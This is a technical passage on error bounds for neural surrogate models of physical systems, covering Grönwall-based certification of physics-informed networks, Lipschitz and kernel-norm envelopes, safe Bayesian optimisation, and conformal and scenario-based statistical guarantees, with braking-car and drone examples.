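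In another test, the reference was a network. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters to predict the motion of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables. They then trained a network with 67,000 parameters to imitate it, and checked the small network against the large one with a tolerance of 0.6, which is 1% of the region's width in each direction. The check took 89 hours and about 3.5 million boxes, even though the Lorenz system has fewer variables than the spacecraft. The amount of computation evidently depends heavily on how complicated the reference is, as well as on the number of variables. The certificate covers only the gap between the two networks. The large network was trained on simulated paths, and how closely it matches the Lorenz equations remains unproved.

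### From the equation to its solution

The physics-informed networks described earlier imitate a solution. Suppose such a network returns the state x̂(t) at time t. Without the exact solution x(t), engineers cannot calculate the network's error directly, but they can calculate how badly the network violates the equation:

r(t) = dx̂/dt − f(x̂).

Numerical analysts call r the residual. "Equation residual" is a clearer name here because r measures the violation of an equation, and hybrid models also have a learned residual, which is a correction to the core.

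A small equation residual does not automatically mean a small error in the solution. To connect the two, let E be the distance between x and x̂. The exact solution changes at the rate f(x), and the network's output changes at the rate f(x̂) + r, so the difference between them changes at the rate f(x) − f(x̂) − r. If L is a Lipschitz constant of f, then f(x) and f(x̂) differ by at most L·E. If the equation residual is never larger than ρ, it follows that

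dE/dt ≤ L·E + ρ.

A debt grows in the same way when interest accrues at the rate L and the debtor keeps borrowing at the rate ρ. Multiplying both sides by exp(−Lt) and integrating gives a limit on the error itself:

E(t) ≤ exp(Lt)·E(0) + ρ·(exp(Lt) − 1)/L.

This is a form of Grönwall's inequality, which turns a limit on how fast a quantity grows into a limit on how large it can be. If L is zero, the second term is ρt. *Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022) used the inequality to certify physics-informed networks. The inequality is useful because engineers can compute its right-hand side without knowing the solution. It also applies to neural abstractions, with ε in place of ρ, because ε and ρ are both limits on an error in a rate of change.

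Suppose a network predicts the braking car's speed as it slows from 20 m/s to a stop at a constant 5.8 m/s², and the network's equation residual never exceeds 0.1 m/s². L is zero because the braking rate doesn't depend on the speed. The stop takes 3.4 seconds, and by the end the predicted speed is off by at most 0.34 m/s and the predicted distance by at most 0.6 m.

The bound can be much worse when L is positive. Suppose another network predicts the temperature of a brake disc on a long descent. In the known equation, the disc heats at a steady rate and cools at 0.01 per second times its excess over the air temperature, so L is 0.01. If the network starts at the right temperature and violates this equation by at most 0.2 °C per second, then by the inequality its error is at most 16 °C after one minute. After ten minutes the bound is about 8,000 °C, which is too large to be useful.

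The limit is so poor because the Lipschitz constant does not reflect the direction of change. The inequality therefore assumes that every error grows, but in the disc equation errors shrink because a disc that is too hot cools faster. If we replace L with −0.01, the bound becomes 20·(1 − exp(−0.01t)), which never exceeds 20 °C.

Hillebrecht and Unger prove a version of this improvement for linear equations. In their test with dx/dt = −2x, the general inequality's bound on a starting error grows by a factor of 55 over two units of time, while the sharper bound shrinks to 2% of its original size. Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, extend the idea to nonlinear equations by using a one-sided Lipschitz constant, which limits only how fast two solutions can move apart. For an equation with one variable, this constant is the largest signed slope of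 f. Their bounds hold only while both the exact solution and the network's output stay in the region for which the constant was calculated.

Some systems do amplify errors. Hillebrecht and Unger tested an inverted pendulum, which a moving cart has to balance upright. They divided four seconds into 50 intervals and restarted the network's prediction at the beginning of each, so the error could grow for only 0.08 seconds. The actual error stayed below the bound throughout, and most of the bound came from errors at the start of the intervals. For equations with a large Lipschitz constant, they suggest observing the system from time to time and restarting the prediction from there, though the guarantee then also depends on those observations.

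The inequality is reliable only if the numbers used in it are. Hillebrecht and Unger describe a way to estimate L from the slopes of f at the training points, and warn that too few points can produce an underestimate and invalidate the bound. If the equation is known, engineers can avoid this by calculating a limit on the slope over the whole region. To save computing time, Hillebrecht and Unger also trained a second network to predict the error bound. In one test they penalised underestimates a thousand times more heavily than overestimates. This makes underestimates less likely, but the second network's output is an estimate rather than a proved bound.

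### Bounding the equation residual everywhere

The number ρ must bound the equation residual at every moment. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) shows formally that a small training loss does not provide such a bound.

Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, examined a published network for the diffusion-sorption equation, which describes how contaminants spread in groundwater. In 10,000 random samples of time and place, the largest squared equation residual was 0.0011. In a million samples it was 21.09, about 19,000 times as large. The network badly violates the equation in a region so small that none of the 10,000 samples fell in it.

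The ∂-CROWN method calculates a bound that holds everywhere. For a given box of times and places, it finds a straight line above and a straight line below each neuron's output and carries these bounds through the layers of the network. It does the same for the network's derivatives, since the equation contains them, and combines the results as the equation prescribes. The bound is very loose for large boxes, so the software repeatedly splits the box whose certified bound is furthest from the largest sampled value.

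The table lists squared equation residuals for the four networks that Eiras and colleagues certified, together with the computing time on a laptop.

| Equation | Largest of 10,000 samples | Largest of 1,000,000 samples | Certified limit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (fluids and traffic flow) | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger (quantum systems) | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
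| Allen-Cahn (separation of alloys) | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion-sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

In the last two rows, a million samples came within about 1% of the certified limit with a tiny fraction of the computation. Without that limit, though, we couldn't tell whether a million samples were enough, just as nothing in the 10,000 samples showed that they were too few. In the Burgers row, the certified limit is nearly six times the largest sampled value, and we can't tell from the samples whether the limit is loose or they missed a larger value.

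Certification time is a serious drawback. Training the Burgers network took 13 minutes, but certifying its equation residual took three days. After almost three hours, the certified bound was still 13, although simple interval arithmetic had only reached 2,780 in the same time. For diffusion-sorption, a conventional solver needs about 60 seconds per evaluation and the network less than 3 milliseconds. Certifying that network took 28 days, enough time for about 40,000 solver runs. Proving the bound therefore makes sense for a surrogate that will run far more often than that, or for one that must produce results faster than the solver can.

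The argument also needs a bound on the error in the solution, and Eiras and colleagues give no formal guarantee of one. They did find that the equation residual and the solution error were correlated when they compared Burgers networks from different stages of training with a numerical solver. The certified bound of 0.103 on the squared residual allows a residual of up to about 0.32. Even if errors did not amplify themselves, this would only limit the solution's error to about 0.32 over the one unit of time in the test. The solution lies between −1 and 1, and the network's measured average error was about 0.0006, so this bound could be hundreds of times larger than the typical error. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a worst case is always at least as bad as an average, but the bound may be too loose for a safety proof.

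The bound is tighter if ρ can vary with time. Grönwall's inequality then adds up the equation residual over time, so a short spike counts only for as long as it lasts. In a second paper with the same main title, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022) prove bounds of this kind for linear equations in which quantities vary over space as well as time. These equations also have conditions at the edges of the region, such as a fixed temperature at both ends of a rod. A network may violate those conditions too, so the bound includes an extra term for such violations. In their heat-equation example, this term is one third of the largest error at the edges.

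### Newer bounds

A large upper limit on the error can mean either that the network is bad or that the limit is loose. Huseynov and colleagues therefore add a lower limit on the error. If the lower limit exceeds the tolerance, engineers know that they need a better network and that a tighter calculation won't help. The lower limit comes from the same reasoning as Grönwall's inequality, starting with the error at time zero and subtracting the most that the equation residual could have cancelled. Many physics-informed networks match the starting state exactly by construction, so the basic lower limit is zero and therefore uninformative. For linear equations, Huseynov and colleagues get around this by using the sign of the equation residual as well as its size.

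Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, derive upper and lower bounds on the error of approximate solutions on complicated shapes. They place the shape inside a simpler one, or a simpler one inside it, so that fast numerical solvers can compute the bounds. Their method works for any approximation whose equation residual they can evaluate, whether or not it comes from a network.

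*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* bounds the error at individual points, which is useful when a safety limit concerns one location, such as the hottest spot on a disc. It first compares the network with the solution of a numerical scheme that approximates the continuous equation using finitely many unknowns. The bound has a separate term for the difference between the scheme and the continuous equation, and that term also has to be controlled.

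Neural operators are a harder case. They take a whole function as input, such as the temperature at every point of a disc, and return the resulting solution. Huseynov and colleagues mention bounds that relate the size of a neural operator to the accuracy it can achieve. Such bounds show that an accurate enough network exists, but training may not produce one. Hillebrecht and Unger's inequalities do not depend on the type of surrogate, so in principle they can certify a neural operator's solution for a particular input function. A guarantee in advance for all inputs would have to cover a space of functions, which is much larger than the boxes that the software can split.

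### The equation may be wrong

In the brake-disc example, the proof shows that the network stays within 20 °C of the known equation. Suppose the descent heats the disc by 2 °C per second. After ten minutes, the equation puts the disc about 200 °C above the air temperature, so the network predicts between 180 and 220 °C above it. But if mud has packed into the wheels and halved the rate of cooling, the real disc is about 380 °C above the air temperature. The brakes are then much hotter than the network predicts, even though the network is still within its proved bound.

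By the end of the descent, the equation's rate of change is wrong by 1.9 °C per second, and the network adds at most 0.2 °C per second of error. Halving the network's error would barely change the total.

Abate and colleagues' definition places an error of this kind in δ, the disturbance of the known equation. The solver takes δ as given, so it can still certify the network if engineers set δ to 0.5 °C per second because they never thought of mud. Engineers can discover that δ should have been 1.9 °C per second only by measuring real discs, including some with mud in the wheels.

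## Bounding the error against the real system by assuming smoothness

Engineers have to take measurements to find out how real discs cool or how hard real brakes slow a car. Each measurement gives the error at one point, but a safety proof needs a bound that also covers the points in between.

Suppose engineers put the braking car on a test bench that holds its speed constant. They measure the residual, which is the real braking minus the core's 6 m/s², at 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 m/s. All ten measurements come out at −0.2 m/s². These measurements fit brakes that deliver 5.8 m/s² at every speed, but they fit equally well if the residual drops to −6 m/s² in a narrow dip around 10 m/s. In that case the brakes would do nothing at 10 m/s, and a car that had slowed to that speed would never get any slower.

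One more measurement at 10 m/s would exclude this dip, but not a similar dip at 9.5 m/s. Any finite set of measurements leaves gaps, and a dip inside a gap can have any depth without changing the data. The data alone therefore put no limit on the worst error. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, note that this is true even if the measurements are exact, because infinitely many functions pass through the same points. Measuring close to the point of interest doesn't help either, according to *Data-driven system analysis of nonlinear systems using polynomial approximation* (2021), since the function could take arbitrarily large values arbitrarily close to a sample.

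Brake engineers don't expect such a dip, because friction between pad and disc normally changes gradually with speed. To get an error bound, they have to assume a numerical limit on how quickly friction can change with speed.

### Limits from a Lipschitz constant

Milanese and Novara use two numbers. The first is a limit e on the measurement noise. The second is a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the unknown function can change per unit change of its input. If yᵢ is the value measured at xᵢ, the function at any other point x must lie between

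lower(x) = the largest of the values yᵢ − e − L·|x − xᵢ|, and

upper(x) = the smallest of the values yᵢ + e + L·|x − xᵢ|.

The true value at xᵢ is within e of the measured one, and the function can change by at most L times the distance between xᵢ and x. Each measurement therefore gives an upper and a lower limit on the true value at x, and these limits widen with distance. All of the limits hold at once, so the engineers can use the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit.

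Milanese and Novara prove that these limits are the tightest possible for the given data and assumptions. At every x, some function that satisfies the assumptions and fits the data comes as close as we like to the upper limit, and another comes as close as we like to the lower one. The estimate halfway between the limits has the smallest guaranteed error. A neural network may well be closer to the truth than this estimate, but no training method can give it a smaller guaranteed error without additional data or assumptions.

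For the braking car, suppose the noise is at most ±0.05 m/s². The envelope is widest at the speeds furthest from any measurement. These are 1 m/s from the nearest one, so the half-width there is 0.05 + L. The table shows the results for three values of L, in m/s² of braking per m/s of speed. The last two columns use this widest half-width at every speed.

| Assumed L | Half-width midway between measurements | Weakest braking | Worst-case stopping distance |
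|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 m/s² | 5.65 m/s² | 35.4 m |
| 0.75 | 0.80 m/s² | 5.00 m/s² | 40.0 m |
| 1 | 1.05 m/s² | 4.75 m/s² | 42.1 m |

The measurements are the same in all three rows. Whether the car provably stops within 40 m depends on the value of L that the engineers assume.

A more careful proof can use the narrower envelope near each measured speed. With L = 1, this lowers the worst case to 38.2 m, and the proof succeeds. It still fails when L exceeds about 1.4.

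More measurements also help, as long as L is right. If the engineers measure every 1 m/s, the half-width for L = 1 falls to 0.55 m/s², and even the simple calculation gives 38.1 m. But as with any black-box model, the number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Covering ten values each of speed, disc temperature and tyre wear takes a thousand measurements.

The measurements provide little evidence about which row of the table is right. Milanese and Novara call a choice of e and L "validated" if at least one function satisfies both limits and fits the data. This test can only show that L is too small. If two measurements 2 m/s apart differed by 1 m/s², the function would have to change by at least 0.9 m/s² between them, which would rule out an L of 0.1. But the ten measurements in the example are all equal, so they validate every L, including zero. Milanese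 and Novara warn that future data may invalidate assumptions that the present data validate.

A single constant for the whole operating domain also works poorly when the system changes abruptly in one part of it. At the edge of an icy patch, the friction coefficient can fall from 0.8 to 0.1 within a few centimetres. An L large enough to allow for that drop would make the envelope too wide to be useful between measurements on dry road. Engineers can assume different constants in different regions, but Milanese and Novara note that suitable regions may be hard to find. They propose an alternative that leads to a hybrid model.

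### Applying the limits to what a network leaves over

The alternative is to fit a function to the data first, by any method, and then bound the remainder, which is the true function minus the fitted one. If the fitted function captures the steep parts, the remainder changes more slowly, and its smaller L gives a narrower envelope.

Milanese and Novara tried this on a water heater, using 3,000 readings of voltage and temperature taken three seconds apart. They trained a network with eight neurons on the first 2,000 readings and tested it on the rest. In simulation, its root mean square error was 0.80 °C. They calculated the limits for the remainder and added the midpoint between them to the network's prediction, which reduced the error to 0.70 °C. Applying the limits directly to the heater, without subtracting the network, gave an error of 0.96 °C.

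Milanese and Novara assumed a Lipschitz constant of 2.7 for the direct version and only 0.07 for the remainder. They rescaled the inputs differently in the two cases, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. To choose the 0.07, they trained a second network on the remainder, found that its steepest slope was 0.06, and rounded up. But the second network's slope may be far below that of the real remainder, because training on the readings doesn't force the network to reproduce a dip that lies between them.

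Engineers can control a network's slope exactly, and *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) does so for a drone that has to land smoothly. Close to the ground, the air pushed down by the rotors produces extra forces that are hard to model. The formal core is the standard equations of motion, with a thrust coefficient measured on a test bench. A network with four hidden layers predicts the extra force from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and rotor speeds. A pilot collected the training data by flying the drone by hand for about six minutes.

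Shi and colleagues used spectral normalisation to limit the network's Lipschitz constant. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor equal to its largest singular value. ReLU neurons never stretch a difference, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' largest singular values. During training, they rescaled every matrix so that this product equalled a number chosen in advance.

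This limit helps the controller calculate rotor speeds. The extra force depends on the rotor speeds, but the controller chooses those speeds to compensate for the force. It therefore predicts the force from the previous rotor speeds, uses that prediction to calculate new speeds, and repeats. If the network's output changes slowly enough with the rotor speeds, each round reduces the remaining error and the calculation converges. In the experiments, the network without spectral normalisation could produce unexpected commands that made the drone crash. Shi and colleagues also compared the normalised network with a baseline controller that had no model of the extra force. The height error at landing was 0.13 m with the baseline and zero with the network. On a path that crossed the edge of a table, where the force changes sharply, the error was 0.153 m with the baseline and 0.027 m with the network.

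Shi and colleagues also prove that the drone's position error eventually shrinks to at most

ε_m / (a·(k − L_a·ρ)),

where a and k are settings of the controller, L_a is the network's Lipschitz constant, and ρ limits how fast the rotor commands change relative to the tracking error. The number ε_m is the largest difference between the real extra force and the network's prediction. Spectral normalisation limits L_a, but the proof simply assumes a limit on ε_m. In support, Shi and colleagues cite the observation that networks generalise well to new cases from almost the same distribution as the training data. That is a statement about typical cases, whereas ε_m is a maximum over the whole operating domain.

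The braking car shows why a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant cannot replace a limit on the real residual's. A network that always outputs −0.2 has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but this gives no information about the brakes. A strict limit on the network can even increase the error. Suppose the real residual drops by 1 m/s² between two speeds 0.2 m/s apart. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 can change its output by at most 0.02 m/s² between them, so it must be wrong by at least 0.49 m/s² at one of the two speeds.

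In general, the Lipschitz constant of the remainder is at most the sum of the network's constant and the real residual's constant. Spectral normalisation gives the network's constant, but engineers have to get the residual's from another source. If they know only the sum, adding the network widens their error envelope. To show that the remainder has a smaller Lipschitz constant than the residual, they need evidence about the real system.

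### Gaussian processes and the function norm

Researchers in robotics often describe the unknown function with a Gaussian process instead, which gives an envelope that holds with a stated probability. The modeller first chooses a kernel k(x,x′), a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs go together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x,x′) = exp(−s²/(2l²)),

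where s is the distance between the inputs and l is a length scale. If l is 5 m/s, the kernel is 0.98 for speeds 1 m/s apart and 0.01 for speeds 15 m/s apart, so a measurement is informative about its neighbours but hardly at all about distant speeds.

Standard formulas then turn the kernel and the measurements into a mean μ(x), which estimates the function, and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. The formula for σ uses only the measurement locations, the kernel and an assumed noise level, not the measured values. With a fixed kernel, ten residuals of −0.2 give the same σ as ten residuals at the same places that jump between −2 and 2. A small standard deviation therefore doesn't show that the real function is smooth.

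The information about smoothness has to come from a third quantity, the function norm. (Its full name is the norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS norm.) A kernel centred on one point is a smooth bump of height 1, and adding up such bumps with different weights αᵢ gives a large family of functions. The squared norm of such a sum is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ,xⱼ).

A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. But a dip much narrower than l requires many large bumps of alternating sign that almost cancel everywhere else, which makes the norm very large. Bounding the norm by B therefore rules out deep, narrow dips, much as a Lipschitz constant does.

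Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove the bound on which much of the later work relies. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every x and after every measurement,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x),  with  β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

R describes the size of the noise, and noise that stays within ±R satisfies the condition. The maximum information gain, γ, is the most that the given number of measurements could reveal about the function, and it depends on the kernel and the operating domain. The probability is only over the measurement noise, since f is fixed. As *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes, an adversary could even choose f, as long as the norm of f stays below the limit.

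β is the sum of B and a second term, and B makes up most of it when the measurements are precise. With ten measurements, noise of ±0.05, 99% confidence and a kernel of height 1, the second term is at most 0.22. This limit holds because Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem requires the formula for σ to assume a fairly high noise level, at which γ cannot exceed 3.5. β is therefore about 1.2 if B is 1 and about 10.2 if B is 10. Chowdhury and Gopalan assume that B is known.

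A limit on the norm is also a stronger assumption than a Lipschitz constant. For the squared exponential kernel, a function with norm B can change by at most B/l per unit of input, so B implies a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant doesn't imply a limit on the norm. Suppose the residual has a kink at the speed below which the braking car's anti-lock system switches off. It can still have a small Lipschitz constant, but no value of B is large enough, because every function with a finite norm for this kernel is infinitely differentiable.

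### What happens when B is wrong

Researchers mostly use this bound in safe Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm searches for a system's best settings by trying them out, but must never try an unsafe one. The settings might be the parameters of a robot's controller or of a medical treatment. The standard algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a few settings known to be safe and tries others only when the lower bound on their performance is above a safety threshold.

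Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt had replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, such as 2, 3 or 4. One reason was that the theoretical bounds were too wide to be useful, partly because of γ. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) replaced γ with a number calculated from the actual measurement points. In their tests, the resulting envelopes were often not much wider than those from rules of thumb, but calculating them still requires B.

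Fiedler and colleagues tested the rule of thumb β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements, calculated the envelope from each set, and checked whether it contained the whole function. On average, the envelope failed to contain the function for 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, so the rule nearly always works for some functions and fails very often for others, and users can't tell from the rule which kind of function they have.

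They then ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The table compares the rule of thumb with three values of B and with an algorithm that uses only a Lipschitz constant for safety. Final performance is the quality of the best setting found, on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the true optimum (100%).

| Safety based on | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
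|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz constant | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With B = 2.5, the average share of unsafe runs was just below the 1% that the theory allows at the chosen confidence level. But the 1% limit is meant to hold for each function separately, which is what matters to someone tuning a single system, and for the worst function the share was more than thirteen times as high.

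Guessing high is safe, but it can make the envelope too wide to be useful. When B was twice the true norm, more than two thirds of the runs never got started, because the envelope was so wide that the algorithm couldn't show any new setting to be safe. In a safety proof, the equivalent is a vacuous guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues add that it isn't clear what a cautious guess would be. The norm can be expressed in many ways, for instance as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, but they know of no realistic case in which someone has turned practical knowledge into a numerical limit on it. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) comes to the same conclusion about typical engineering knowledge.

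The kernel can also be wrong. In another experiment, Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt a length scale four times the true one, and some runs were again unsafe.

Their alternative algorithm still uses a Gaussian process to decide which settings look promising. It decides which are safe using only a lower limit like Milanese and Novara's, based on a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit. As in Aswani and colleagues' controller, a bad learned model can then reduce performance but not safety.

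The algorithm's zero unsafe runs only show how well it works with a correct L, because the experiment tested a wrong B but not a wrong L. Fiedler and colleagues generated the test functions themselves, so they could evaluate each one on a fine grid, find its steepest slope and add 10%. Nobody can do that with an unknown function. They argue for L on the grounds that practitioners can understand it. A brake engineer can discuss whether braking might change by 1 m/s² when the speed changes by 1 m/s, and can compare the answer with data on pad materials. It is hard to imagine a similar discussion about whether the norm is 2.5 or 10.

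### Estimating the constants from data

If engineers cannot derive L from what they know about the system, they may try to estimate it from the measurements. The simplest estimate is the steepest slope between any two of them, after allowing for noise:

L̂ = the largest value of (|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2e) / |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

*Identification of nonlinear controllers from data* (2013) proves that, under suitable conditions, such an estimate approaches the true constant as the number of measurements goes to infinity. But with finite data the estimate can only be too low, never too high, which is unsafe. For the ten equal braking measurements, the estimate is zero.

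The usual remedy is to add a margin to L. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) recommends a value slightly larger than the smallest L consistent with the data. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, because the data contain no information about slopes between the measurements.

The estimate also needs the noise limit e, which may itself be uncertain. *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) estimates e from the data, given an estimate of L, and multiplies the result by a safety factor of at least 1. This works only if the estimate of L is good, since roughness and noise can produce the same measurements. For example, if two braking measurements taken at speeds 2 m/s apart differ by 0.1 m/s², the residual could be constant with noise of ±0.05 m/s², or the measurements could be exact and the residual could have a slope of 0.05 m/s² per m/s.

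Other researchers estimate L by extrapolating beyond the steepest slopes in the data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), whose safety method needs a Lipschitz constant, describes the procedure. The software repeatedly draws a batch of random pairs from the data and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these slopes and takes the distribution's upper end point as the estimate of L. Unlike the simple estimate, this one can exceed every observed slope. The procedure also assumes that the steepest slopes follow such a distribution and that the data already show enough of it. If the function has a narrow dip between the measurements, none of the batches will include its slope.

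Random sampling can find such dips eventually. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) estimates L from measurements at points drawn uniformly and independently from the whole domain, and rounds the estimate up to the next value on a grid. For any given function, the estimate becomes large enough after a finite number of measurements, but that number depends on the unknown function. If the steep part covers 1% of the domain, 300 random points all miss it with a probability of about 5%. If it covers 0.001%, reaching the same probability takes about 300,000 points. To know when to stop, engineers have to assume a minimum size for the steep part, which is again an assumption about smoothness.

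*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) calculates how many samples this can take in the worst case. With n random samples of a function of m inputs, the probability of missing the true constant by more than a tolerance δ is at most

3·exp(−n·κ·δ^(2m−1)),

where κ is a constant that depends on m. To measure the steepest slope, two samples must land close to the steepest point and on roughly opposite sides of it, which becomes much less likely as the number of inputs grows. With a tolerance of 0.1, going from one input to three reduces the last factor from 0.1 to 0.00001. If κ stayed the same, engineers would need 10,000 times as many samples for the same confidence. (Fiedler and colleagues point to Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) for an overview of such estimates and newer results on the number of samples they need.)

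According to *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026), it is still impossible to estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L without sampling every possible input, because L is a maximum over all of them. The data can only support a lower confidence bound, a number that L exceeds with a stated probability. A user can raise this number by demanding less confidence, until it probably overestimates L. But a safety proof needs a number that L does not exceed, and the data provide no confidence level for the claim that L stays below the raised number.

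Estimates of B have the same difficulty. *PACSBO* (2024) replaces the guessed norm with one estimated from data, and assumes only that the unknown function's norm is finite for the chosen kernel. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives statistical guarantees for such an estimate and uses it to tune controllers in physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, with better performance and safety than earlier methods.

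A guarantee on the estimated norm needs more than the assumption that the true norm is finite. For the squared exponential kernel, we can always construct a function with a finite norm that is zero at every measured point but not zero somewhere else. Adding a large multiple of this function to the true function makes the norm as large as we like without changing exact measurements. We therefore also need an assumption that makes such additions unlikely, for example that the unknown function resembles functions the software generates at random.

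Fiedler and colleagues have a more practical objection to estimating L in safe optimisation. The measurements needed for the estimate must already be safe. A doctor cannot try dangerous treatment settings to learn how quickly settings become dangerous. The objection matters less for the braking car, because engineers can overheat its brakes on an empty test track, where a 60 m stop does no harm.

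## Bounding the error statistically from held-out data

The engineers can also use test-track stops to bound the error without a Lipschitz constant or function norm. They record many stops, count how often errors of each size occur, and claim only that such errors will occur about as often in future stops.

### Split conformal prediction

The most common method is split conformal prediction. For the braking car it works as follows:

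1. Split the recorded stops at random into a training set and a held-out set of n stops.
2. Train the network on the training set only.
3. For each held-out stop, calculate the size of the difference between the real braking and the hybrid model's prediction. Sort these n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable failure probability α, and use the error of rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the half-width ε of the envelope. (The brackets mean rounding up.)

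For example, with 199 held-out stops and α = 0.05, k is 190, so the envelope's width ε is the tenth-largest error. The next stop's error is then at most ε with probability at least 1−α.

This guarantee requires the n held-out stops and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. The proof uses the new error's rank among all n+1 errors, counted from the smallest. Because every ordering is equally likely, the new error has the same chance of taking each rank from 1 to n+1. It can exceed ε only if its rank is above k, and there are n+1−k such ranks. Since k is at least (n+1)(1−α), the probability that the new error exceeds ε is at most α.

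The proof doesn't depend on the network or the shape of the error distribution, so a bad network only widens the envelope. But the proof doesn't limit the new stop's error if that error is more likely than the others to rank high. The stops must therefore be held out of training, because a network usually fits its training stops better than new ones, and a new error would tend to rank near the top.

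### How many cases a guarantee takes

The rank k cannot exceed n, because the engineers have only n errors. For α = 0.01, they therefore need at least 99 held-out stops, and with exactly 99 the envelope is as wide as the largest error.

A safety proof needs the error to stay inside the envelope during the whole stop. Suppose the model divides each stop into 100 time steps. If the engineers calculate a separate bound for each step, the failure probabilities can add up, so keeping the total to 0.01 allows only 0.0001 per step. That takes at least 9,999 held-out stops. If they instead score each stop by its largest error at any step, the guarantee covers the whole stop, and 99 held-out stops are enough again.

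Scoring whole stops gives the envelope the same width at every step, even if the model predicts some steps much better than others. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) multiply the error at each step by a weight before taking the largest. Steps with typically large errors get a small weight and therefore a wider envelope. They choose the weights using a separate part of the data, because choosing them on the remaining held-out cases would make those cases look better than new ones.

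Each stop counts as one case, however many readings the engineers take during it. A hundred readings from one stop share the same brakes, tyres and road, so they contain little information about the next stop.

The 99% is also an average over all the held-out sets the engineers might have recorded. An unlucky set contains only small errors and gives an envelope that is too narrow. With 99 independent stops, the true coverage is below 97% only if all 99 errors are among the smallest 97% of possible errors, which happens with probability 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5%. To be 95% confident that the true coverage is at least 99%, the engineers need 299 stops.

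By the same arithmetic, establishing a very low failure rate takes many runs. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails, the engineers need about 3 million independent runs with no failures. At one stop per minute, day and night, that takes almost six years. If one run fails, they need about 4.7 million runs in total.

### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation also bounds the failure rate from samples, but it can choose several numbers at once. The software draws N random cases and finds the best values that satisfy a constraint in every one of them. For an error envelope, it looks for the smallest half-width that covers all N errors, which is simply the largest error. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use the theorem that

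N ≥ (2/α)·(ln(1/β) + d)

samples are enough for convex constraints. Here α is the share of future cases that may violate the constraint, β is the probability that the sample is misleading, and d counts the values the software chooses. With α = 0.01, β = 0.001 and d = 1, N is 1,582. Reducing β to one in a million raises N only to 2,964, but reducing α to 0.001 makes it ten times as large. The formula is cautious for a single largest error, where a direct calculation gives 688 samples for the first of these cases.

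Smith and colleagues apply the method to simulated drone racing. A learned controller flies the drone, and they want to find the starting states from which it will reach its target safely. They simulate flights from pairs of neighbouring starting states, use the same commands for both, and record how far apart the two paths drift. They use the largest drift at each time step as the bound. A starting state is in the certified region if its predicted path remains safe even with that much drift.

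This region is deliberately small, so during the race the software also tests a ball of states around the nearest point on the region's boundary. It simulates N flights from random states in the ball. If any flight fails, it shrinks the ball and tests again with new flights. If the drone is outside both the region and the ball, a model-based controller takes over and steers it back towards a certified state. Smith and colleagues report that this method achieved safe overtaking more often than baseline methods did.

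The published proof has a gap, though, because it bounds the drift separately at each time step but assigns the whole path the same failure probability α as a single step. The separate bounds can fail on different flights, as with the 100 steps of a stop. A valid version would set d to the number of time steps, which for 100 steps raises N from 1,582 to about 21,400. Smith and colleagues leave one part of the guarantee for future work. The ball's certificate treats the last batch of flights as a fresh test, although the software repeated the process until a batch passed.

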